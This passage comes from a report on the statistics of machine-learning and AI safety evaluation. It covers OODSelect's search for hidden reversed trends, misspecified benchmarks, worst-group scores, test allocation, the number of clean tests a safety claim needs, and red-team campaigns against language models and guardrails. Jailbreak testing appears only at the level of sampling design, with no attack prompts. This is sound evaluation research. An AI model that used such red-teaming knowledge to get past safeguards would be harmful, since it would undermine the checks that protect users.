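Newer methods do much better. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) lists 16.1% for standard training on Colored MNIST and about 73% for the best methods, presumably in the reversed domain. This improvement may not carry over to harder problems. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) points out that Colored MNIST has a simple cue that changes greatly between domains, while the changes in many other tests are subtler and involve many features at once.

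### Accuracy on the line

Colored MNIST can't show how common such failures are, because its designers built the reversal into it. *Accuracy on the Line* tested many classifiers on more natural data, with results that seemed reassuring. Classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data, which resemble their training data, were usually more accurate on new data from a different source too. This held for several sets of photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and across different classifier designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificially altered pictures and for the Camelyon17 tissue test.

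The name comes from a graph with one point for each model, with accuracy on familiar data on one axis and accuracy on new data on the other. The points lie close to a rising line when the accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line shows how models compare with each other, so every model could lose 20 percentage points on the new data and the points could still lie close to a line.

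If the pattern holds, a developer can choose the model that does best on familiar data and expect it to do best elsewhere. Many researchers also took the pattern as evidence that misleading cues, usually called spurious correlations, are rare in practice. A model that relied on such a cue would do better on familiar data and worse where the cue fails, so its point would fall below the line. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) seemed to support this view. It compared nine training methods on seven datasets, in a collection called DomainBed, and found that carefully done standard training matched the best methods on every dataset.

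But a rising line over a whole test set can contain a falling line over part of it. Suppose three models take a test of 100 new images, of which 20 are unusual:

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Right on 80 ordinary images | Right on 20 unusual images | Accuracy on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60 | 14 | 74% |
| B | 80% | 68 | 10 | 78% |
| C | 90% | 76 | 6 | 82% |

Model C is the best on familiar data and on the new data as a whole, but by far the worst on the unusual images. If nobody has labelled those 20 images as a separate regime, the test results won't show the problem.

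### How OODSelect searches for the exceptions

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a way to search for such images without labels for the regimes. "Out-of-distribution", the OOD in the method's name, means that the data come from a different source than the training data. OODSelect works as follows:

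1. Train many different models on the same familiar data. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, with designs that ranged from old image classifiers to modern ones.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on familiar data that it has not seen.
3. Run every model on every new example and record the results in a matrix **Z**, with one row per model and one column per example. The entry *Z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if model *i* is right on example *j* and 0 otherwise.
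4. Choose how many examples to select, *S*, and look for the *S* columns that make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples with models that played no part in the search.

Step 4 can't go through every possible subset, because there are far too many. OODSelect instead gives each example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

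corr(familiar accuracy, weighted new accuracy) + λ(*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)².

The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*, and λ sets its strength. Most of the weights end up near 0 or 1, which makes it clear which examples to select. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, so another subset may have an even lower correlation.

For step 5, the researchers split the models at random. They used 60% for the search and 20% to choose among its settings, and reported results on the remaining 20%.

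### What the search found

The strongest example uses chest X-rays. Models trained on four image collections to detect any abnormality were tested on 71,433 images from another institution. Across all of these images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86. Across a selected 55,000 of them (77%), it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on this subset. The paper's appendix gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for the same number of images.

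Terra Incognita is a set of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 pictures from a new location and −0.77 over 1,000 selected ones. The table shows these results and those for the other datasets. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. VLCS contains photographs from four collections. The models for PACS were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches.

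| Dataset | Correlation, all new examples | Selected examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.60 or −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
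| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues state that their conclusions don't change with this measure. That is true for the X-rays and the comments. But for Terra Incognita the rank correlation is only slightly more than one standard error below zero, and for PACS and the fifth hospital it is positive. In those last two cases, a few unusual models may account for the negative result. PACS is weak evidence in any case, since the ordinary correlation was only −0.30 on 250 sketches and reached zero by about 750.

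A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. The X-ray models must have differed much more in accuracy on the 16,433 images that OODSelect left out than on the 55,000 it selected. The overall trend is positive, so each point of accuracy lost on the selected images must be offset by a gain of more than 3.3 points on the rest.

The 77% may also overstate how many X-rays are affected. Suppose that only 5,000 images have a reversed trend, with accuracy falling from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest, and that every model gets another 50,000 right. Over all 55,000, accuracy falls from 96.4% to 94.5%, and the correlation can be −1 even though nine-tenths of the images show no reversal. OODSelect searches for a low correlation at a fixed subset size, so it can fill a subset with such neutral images.

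In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an account from the researchers' own university, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi makes the stronger claim that the model with the best average performance could be the "worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the selected subsets, but a negative correlation shows only that models with better averages tend to do worse on a subset, not that the best one does worst.

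### Can a search find any pattern?

With 71,433 images to choose from, a search could find a negative correlation in pure noise just by picking the images on which the weaker models happened to be lucky. This is the winner's curse again. Testing on held-out models is a good defence against it, because luck on one set of models should not carry over to others. The negative correlation also appeared on the held-out models.

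The correlation was 0.84 on 55,000 randomly chosen X-rays and 0.89 on 1,000 random Terra Incognita pictures, so small size alone doesn't explain the reversal. Picking the images that looked least like the training data didn't produce the reversal either. When the researchers repeated the X-ray test with entirely different families of model design for the search and the final measurement, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

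These results are hard to explain if models differ in only one trait, as in the Rasch model, because a subset's line could then fall in held-out models only by chance.

The control for difficult images is less convincing. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that models most often got wrong, found correlations near zero, and concluded that OODSelect doesn't just pick hard or badly labelled examples. But at every selection size up to 1,000 X-rays, the correlation was exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every image wrong and so accuracy didn't vary. With 7,500 images, where accuracy presumably did vary, the correlation was −0.44.

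Wrong labels could produce a falling line without any misleading cue. In a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 10% on images with the wrong label, while one that is right 70% of the time will score 30%. Label errors can't plausibly affect most of the 55,000 X-rays, but they could affect a small core of the subset. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) give a related explanation in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showing that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

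The main gap is that the researchers selected 55,000 X-rays and then reported the correlation on those same X-rays, though with different models. This is good evidence that the pattern exists in those images, but it doesn't show how often the pattern would appear in next year's patients at the same hospital. To find out, a tester could run OODSelect on half of the images, train a program to recognise the kind it selected, and use the program to pick images from the other half. If the correlation on those is also negative, the selected images belong to a real regime that a tester can sample again.

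Describing the regime in words would be even better, and the X-rays offer some clues. The paper reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (problems of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area. But one pleural label applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for it to define the subset. For the other image datasets, the researchers asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected pictures apart. The answers for the wildlife pictures included "frost" and "motion blur", which are plausible. But the answers for VLCS, a dataset of ordinary scenes, included "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues judge this method too inconsistent to rely on.

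According to the preprint, the overall correlation "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. The weaker wording in the published conference abstract, "can be", fits the evidence better. Two or three of the datasets show a clear reversal, the others show a weak or uncertain one, and the seven tests are not a random sample. "Artifact" is also a little strong, since the model with the best accuracy on familiar data does tend to have the best average accuracy on new data.

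### Tests in which the cue never fails

Accuracy on the line may also appear because the new data contain the same misleading cue as the old. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. If patients at the next hospital have tubes too, the classifier will also do well there, but it will miss undiagnosed patients, who have no tube yet and need it most.

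Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if it is supposed to test whether models rely on such cues but never penalises them for it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by three of the same authors, states that a test penalises this reliance only if the link between cue and label reverses in the new data, as in Colored MNIST, or becomes much weaker. The paper also proves that a benchmark with such a reversal won't show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data.

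By this standard, most leading benchmarks fail, because models still show accuracy on the line. This offers another explanation for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result. Standard training may have matched the specialised methods because the tests contained few of the failures those methods are meant to prevent. A later abstract of the same work recommends looking for natural events that break a cue, such as a pandemic.

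The researchers advise others to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. A test that reverses a cue will lack the rising line, but a test can also lack it for other reasons, including the noise that Sanyal and colleagues describe. The pattern can also depend on which models are compared. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compared a more varied set of models and found other patterns in some real datasets. And a researcher who picks benchmarks by how models perform on them is selecting on the outcome. It is safer to start with a known cue, such as the chest tube, and collect examples without it.

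"Misspecified" also applies only to the question of whether models rely on misleading cues. A hospital that wants to know how often a classifier will be right on its own patients needs a fair sample of those patients, even if most have chest tubes.

### The limits of a worst-regime score

Researchers who study misleading cues now often report accuracy on the worst group alongside the average. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does so on four datasets, including Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, a classifier must tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually matches the type of bird. Each of the four groups is one combination of bird type and background.

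The smallest group, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, while land birds on land have 3,498, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). If a classifier is right on 60% of pictures in the smallest group and 97% in the other three, its average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training pictures, is still 96.6%.

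Accuracy on a group this small is hard to measure precisely. If the true accuracy is 75%, a test on 56 pictures has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a test set with 642 pictures of water birds on land, which reduces the margin to about 3 points.

The worst regime's measured failure rate also tends to rise with the number of regimes, because of the winner's curse. If a model fails on 20% of targets in every regime and a tester tries 50 targets per regime, the highest measured rate will average about 27% with five regimes and 35% with 100.

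The score also depends on how the tester draws the groups. In the Waterbirds example, the lowest accuracy is 96.4% when the pictures are grouped only by background, 95.1% when they are grouped only by type of bird, and 60% when they are grouped by both. Merging two groups gives a rate between theirs, so broader groups can hide a failure but can't create one. If every target is its own group, a single failure makes the worst-regime failure rate 100%.

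Waterbirds has known groups to compare because its images were made by placing birds on chosen backgrounds. With harmful requests, a tester has to guess whether subject, language, wording or some combination of these matters, and can't try every combination because the groups quickly become too small. A worst-regime rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes how the groups were defined and how many targets each contained.

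## Dividing a fixed test budget between one regime and many

A tester with a fixed budget of 600 tests can run them all in one regime, which gives a precise failure rate for that regime but no information about the others, or spread them over 12 regimes, which gives a rough rate for each. The difference in precision is easiest to calculate when the model never fails, which is also a result that developers like to report.

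If a model fails on a share *p* of the targets in a regime, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 600 clean tests the bound is 0.5%, and for 50 it is 5.8%. (The two-sided intervals given earlier for the standard lists have a slightly higher upper end, 7.1% for 50 tests.)

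The table compares four ways to divide 600 tests among regimes, assuming that the model has one weak regime out of 12 and never fails in the other 11, and that the tester picks regimes at random.

| Regimes tested | Tests in each | Upper bound for each regime if clean | Chance of finding a failure if the weak regime's rate is 10% | Same, if its rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
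| 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 100 | 3.0% | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| 12 | 50 | 5.8% | 99.5% | 39.5% |

A tester who picks one of 12 regimes at random misses the weak one 11 times out of 12. A tester who runs 50 tests in every regime misses a 10% failure rate only 0.5% of the time, but a 1% rate about 60% of the time. When nobody knows which regime is weak, spreading the tests is always at least as likely to find a failure as putting them all in one regime. The advantage is small for rare failures. If the weak regime fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of finding a failure is 4.9% with the tests spread over 12 regimes and 3.8% with all of them in one.

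If all 600 tests in the last row are clean, the 0.5% bound still holds, but only for the equal-weight average of the 12 failure rates. That average would be under 0.5% even if one regime had a failure rate of 5.8% and the other 11 had a rate of zero.

The 5.8% bounds also hold only one at a time. If every regime failed slightly more than 5.8% of the time, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed all 50 of its tests. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, discuss a simple correction that replaces the bound with ln(*M*/0.05)/*n* for *M* categories. For 12 regimes of 50 tests this gives 11%, and the exact version gives 10.4%. Colombi and colleagues warn against lowering *M* to nine when only nine of the 12 regimes have no failures, because the results determined which regimes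 to count, and the bound then fails more often than it should.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

In a July 2026 paper on what red-team evaluations can prove, Kaur calculates how many clean tests various safety claims require. The calculation assumes the tests are roughly independent and the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter judge counts more responses as failures, which raises the failure rate and makes it easier to detect.

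Kaur compares two possibilities, that the model fails at a rate *p* or at half that rate, since a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

With 520 clean tests and *p* = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. The table shows how many clean tests would make a larger difference.

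| Claim | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how serious a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last row. With at most 100,000 tests, nobody can establish even the weakest claim for failure rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can certify safety against common failures, and that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest ones.

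The numbers are optimistic for real lists, because some requests repeat others. According to Kaur, the 520 requests in AdvBench satisfy the first three rows at 1%. But Golchin and Wetter counted only 207 distinct requests, which satisfy only the first row. The failure rates are assumptions, because few developers have published measured rates for their models.

Kaur also states that, at a 1% failure rate, a clean result on 520 requests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results point towards a lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times and a model with half that rate about three times. A single failure still proves that the model can give a harmful answer.

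How failures are spread over the regimes also matters. An overall failure rate of 0.1% could mean that the model fails on 10% of requests in a regime that makes up 1% of the target distribution. Ruling this out takes 2,995 clean tests with random requests, but only 29 inside that regime. This large reduction depends on knowing which regime is weak, because running 29 tests in each of 100 equally large regimes takes 2,900 tests, almost as many as random testing.

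### Better tests instead of more tests

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence per test than a fixed list. In an adaptive campaign, an expert bases each request on the model's previous replies, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. The same drop would take about 4,400 clean requests from a fixed list at a 0.1% failure rate. If the campaign instead broke 85% of strong models and still 90% of weak ones, a failed attempt would reduce the odds only to two-thirds.

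The tester therefore needs to know how often the campaign succeeds against weak models and how often against strong ones. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate on a reference model known to have the weakness. Laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their testers break them.

Developers often train a model further to make a failure rarer, after which 2,000 responses may contain no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reverses and amplifies the effect of that training until failures become common, measures them there, and uses the result to estimate the rate in the real model. This could avoid the huge samples in Kaur's table, but it requires access to the model's internal scores, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the assumed relationship between the amplified model and the real one holds.

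### Sampling from every regime

In stratified sampling, the tester draws a random sample of a chosen size from each regime and combines the failure rates with fixed weights. If regime *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, failure rate αⱼ and *n*ⱼ tests, the standard error of the weighted average is

√( Σ *w*ⱼ² αⱼ(1 − αⱼ) / *n*ⱼ ).

For a fixed total number of tests, this is smallest when *n*ⱼ is proportional to *w*ⱼ√(αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. It gives more tests to regimes with a large weight or a failure rate close to 50%, where results vary most.

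The table divides 400 tests among the four regimes introduced at the beginning. Their failure rates are 1%, 4%, 10% and 45%, and they make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of requests in use, respectively.

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Standard error, equal-weight average | Standard error, average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.55 points | 0.84 points |
| Proportional to use | 280 | 80 | 32 | 8 | 4.63 points | 0.82 points |
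| Neyman, equal weights | 36 | 72 | 110 | 182 | 1.37 points | 1.27 points |
| Neyman, weights from use | 195 | 110 | 67 | 28 | 2.57 points | 0.71 points |

Neyman allocation is best only for the average it was designed for. The version for equal weights puts 182 tests in regime D, which barely affects the average weighted by actual use, and only 36 in regime A, which affects it a lot. Its standard error for that average is 1.27 points, while 400 requests drawn at random from actual use, without regard to regime, would give 0.88. A tester therefore has to choose the weights before allocating the tests.

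Running the same number of tests in each regime is a good choice when readers want to compare regimes or know the worst one. Dividing tests in proportion to each regime's share of use suits estimating the average failure rate in use when the tester knows little about the rates in each regime. Neyman allocation is worth considering when one average matters most and the tester can roughly estimate the rates from an earlier version of the model.

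### Choosing the allocation from early results

A tester who doesn't know the failure rates can run a small pilot test first, but this works badly when failures are rare. In ten tests of regime C, the chance of seeing no failures is 35%. The estimated failure rate is then zero, so the Neyman formula allocates no further tests to C and the tester never corrects the mistake.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured the damage on simulated data with five groups, where a model's error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of the ideal allocation, which requires knowing how much the results vary in each group:

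| Method | Mean squared error, relative to the ideal |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1.36–1.49 |
| Pilot, then Neyman allocation | 3.8–37.9 |
| Always testing the group that looks most useful | 4.7–78.8 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 |

The proposed method, TS-Neyman, treats each group's variability as uncertain. Before each test, it uses the results so far to draw a plausible value for every group's variability, then picks the group where one more result would reduce the error most. A group with few results has a wide range of plausible values, so the method keeps returning to it.

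The same pattern appeared in a test with real online comments, where an equal split did even better, with an error at most 1.21 times the ideal. A tester without special software can therefore split the budget equally and lose fairly little accuracy.

Even good allocation often saves only a modest number of tests. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examines how to divide human reviews between the types of response that a model judge grades well and those it grades badly. In the best case, where the judge graded some types much better than others, uneven allocation saved 12.9% of the human reviews. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found error reductions of 3% and 7% with two judge models on one dataset, and notes that the same allocation rule can help or harm depending on the data and the judge.

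Morikawa and colleagues warn that an allocation designed to estimate one average can neglect a small group that matters for safety. They advise setting a minimum number of tests for every group and publishing the numbers. The minimum has to be high enough to give a useful estimate of each group's failure rate. *FailureScope* (2026) treats three tests per cluster as enough for a reliable failure rate, but three tests with no failures still leave an upper bound of 63% on that rate.

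### A broad first pass, then depth

A two-stage test uses some of the budget to look for weak regimes and the rest to measure them. With 600 tests and 12 regimes, a tester could run 20 in each regime and keep 360 for the second stage. A regime with a 10% failure rate would have an 88% chance of showing at least one failure in its 20 tests. If two regimes looked weak, the tester could run 180 new targets in each and measure a failure rate near 10% to within about 4 percentage points.

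The second stage needs new targets to avoid the winner's curse. The other ten regimes remain poorly measured, because even 20 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 14% on a regime's failure rate.

Very small first stages leave much larger gaps. *CART* (2026) describes a run of 99 tests over 12 risk categories. The first pass of 12 tests found no failures, and the 13th test produced the first sign of one. Of the 87 tests after the first pass, 58 went to the two categories that looked weakest, which left 29 for the other ten, or about three each.

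Concentrating tests on weak spots works well for collecting failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent that handled 70 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. It gave each task an impact score from 1 for a harmless lookup to 5 for an irreversible action, and compared ways to choose which trials to examine. With 50 trials, the paper's method found failures worth 215 impact points, compared with 62 for spreading the trials evenly. The method used 2.8% of its trials on tasks that never failed in the recordings, compared with 34% for even spreading.

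A simpler rule, which multiplied each task's impact by its failure rate so far, did almost as well, with 205 points. The totals include repeated failures of the same task, so they don't measure how many different problems each method found.

The results of such a search don't show how often the agent fails. Based on figures reported by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, their method found about 44 failures in 50 trials, while spreading trials evenly found about 22. Treating the first sample as random would make the agent's failure rate look twice as high as it was. They also point out that a task with few trials and no failures is unexamined rather than safe.

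### Small sets that cover a large one

Some attacks need so much computation that a tester can afford only about 50 targets. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, chose 50 requests from 278 in five HarmBench categories by looking for a subset that resembles the whole list as closely as possible. They measured the similarity φ between every pair of requests and looked for the subset *S* with the highest value of

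*f*(*S*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ φ(*i*, *j*),

where *i* runs over all 278 requests and *j* over the 50 in the subset. In words, find the closest match in the subset for each request on the full list and add up the similarities.

A program built the subset one request at a time, always adding the one that raised total similarity most. It selected separately within each category, taking 10 requests on chemical and biological harm, 14 on cybercrime, 11 on other illegal activities, 11 on misinformation and 4 on harassment. The average similarity was 0.629, 11.1% above a random choice with the same quotas and close to the best possible value of 0.631. The comparison covered ten selection methods.

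Choosing requests by the similarity of their text prevents the near-duplicates that a random draw might contain, but requests with similar wording may still differ in how often a model fails on them. The usual margins of error also don't apply, because each request's probability of being selected is unknown. An unusual request that represents only itself counts as much in the failure rate as one that represents 20 others, unless the tester weights each request by the number it represents.

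A random subset is easier to interpret. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random with a published seed, so anyone can repeat the draw. The sample contained 13 copyright requests and 5 harassment requests, compared with the 12.5 and 3 expected from the full list's proportions. This is a fair sample of HarmBench, and the tester could have removed the remaining differences by fixing the number of requests per category in advance. A coverage-based subset is more useful for finding many kinds of failure with few tests.

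### Private test sets

A published test set loses value once developers train on it, so MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps half of its AILuminate safety test private. The test covers 12 hazard categories and has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private official prompts in each language. If the official prompts are divided evenly, each category has 1,000, and a model with no failures in a category has an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate there. A test this large covers many categories in depth, but few university researchers could afford to run an expensive attack on every prompt.

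MLCommons designed the practice and official sets to be statistically equivalent, so if a model does much better on the practice set, a likely explanation is that it was trained on those prompts.

The explanation is less clear when the sets differ in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested programs that screen prompts for a language model. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 new private prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The private prompts disguised harmful aims in professional language, while many public ones stated them openly, so the drop could come from the harder style as well as from training on public data.

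Outsiders can't check whether the requests on a private list are really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found the faults in a public list by making that check. *Know2Guess* (2026) suggests a compromise in which a trusted body keeps a hidden test, refreshes it from recent sources and publishes the old version after a delay. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST, a US government agency, announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers can't see.

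Secrecy does nothing about selection bias. A private list of blunt English requests still measures only how a model handles blunt English requests.

### When one narrow split is enough

A developer whose main worry is one catastrophic hazard, such as help with a biological weapon, may reasonably spend the whole budget on it. An upper bound of 6% on the failure rate would be useless for a failure that could kill many people. Even a bound of 0.5% may be too high, but spreading the tests over insults and copyright would raise it further.

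Expensive grading is another good reason. If only a chemist can tell whether an answer would help a poisoner, the budget may cover 50 answers. Those 50 can be more informative than 600 graded by an unreliable program, because the program's false alarms can outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. When costs differ between regimes, the Neyman formula divides each regime's number of tests by the square root of the cost per test, so a regime that costs four times as much to grade gets half as many tests.

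A fixed narrow set is also enough for a regression test, the before-and-after check described earlier, and can consist of the exact requests that the model previously answered. A set meant to predict the score on a larger benchmark needs to be chosen more carefully. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) found that when the best existing method picked 5% of a benchmark, the largest error was typically about 14% but reached 35% for the worst subset.

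*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) shows how to state the limits of a narrow test in advance. Its tool, SimpleAudit, compares models for buyers who have no suitable benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency. The researchers tested it with eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law. In each scenario, one model plays the user and another grades the conversation from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

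The tool comes with a "claim contract" that allows a buyer to say which of two models did better on these scenarios, with this judge and these settings. It does not allow claims that a model is safe in general, that the scenarios cover every hazard, or that anyone has certified the model for use. After ten runs, a model's score varied by about one point out of 100, but this only shows that the score is stable on these eight scenarios. Other scenarios could give a different score.

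Gautam and colleagues also report the share of scenarios with the worst grade separately from the average. A model that gets the best grade on seven scenarios and the worst on the eighth still averages 87.5 out of 100. When they compared two models for a Norwegian buyer, which model was safer depended on the scenario category and the measure they used.

No narrow test can show that a model is robust in general. After 600 tests without a failure in one of 12 regimes, the model could still fail every time in the other 11, so its average failure rate, with regimes weighted equally, could be as high as about 92%. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks and real use, since a clean result on one set of requests places no limit on failures elsewhere unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages, Kaur found that benchmark requests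 were about three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### What a report should state

Many published results omit information readers need to interpret them. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in 2026, states that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

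Giving both numbers may still not be enough. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters in use because a user normally gets one response.

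A report on a safety test should include:

- the target distribution that the score is meant to describe;
- the rule for choosing the targets, and the date on which the testers fixed it, so that readers can see whether they had already seen results;
- the weights used in any average, and where they came from;
- the number of targets and failures in each regime, as whole numbers, with the number of responses drawn per target;
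- the worst regime, its failure rate and how many regimes the testers compared;
- the regimes that the testers know about but did not test.

For a test of 12 regimes, this takes a table of counts and a few sentences: "This test estimates how often the model complies with single-message harmful requests in English. On 2 March, before running the model, we fixed 12 harm categories and drew 50 requests at random from our pool for each. We collected one response per request. The model failed on 9 of 600 requests, or 1.5% with categories weighted equally. Fraud was the worst category, with 5 failures out of 50. We did not test other languages or longer conversations."
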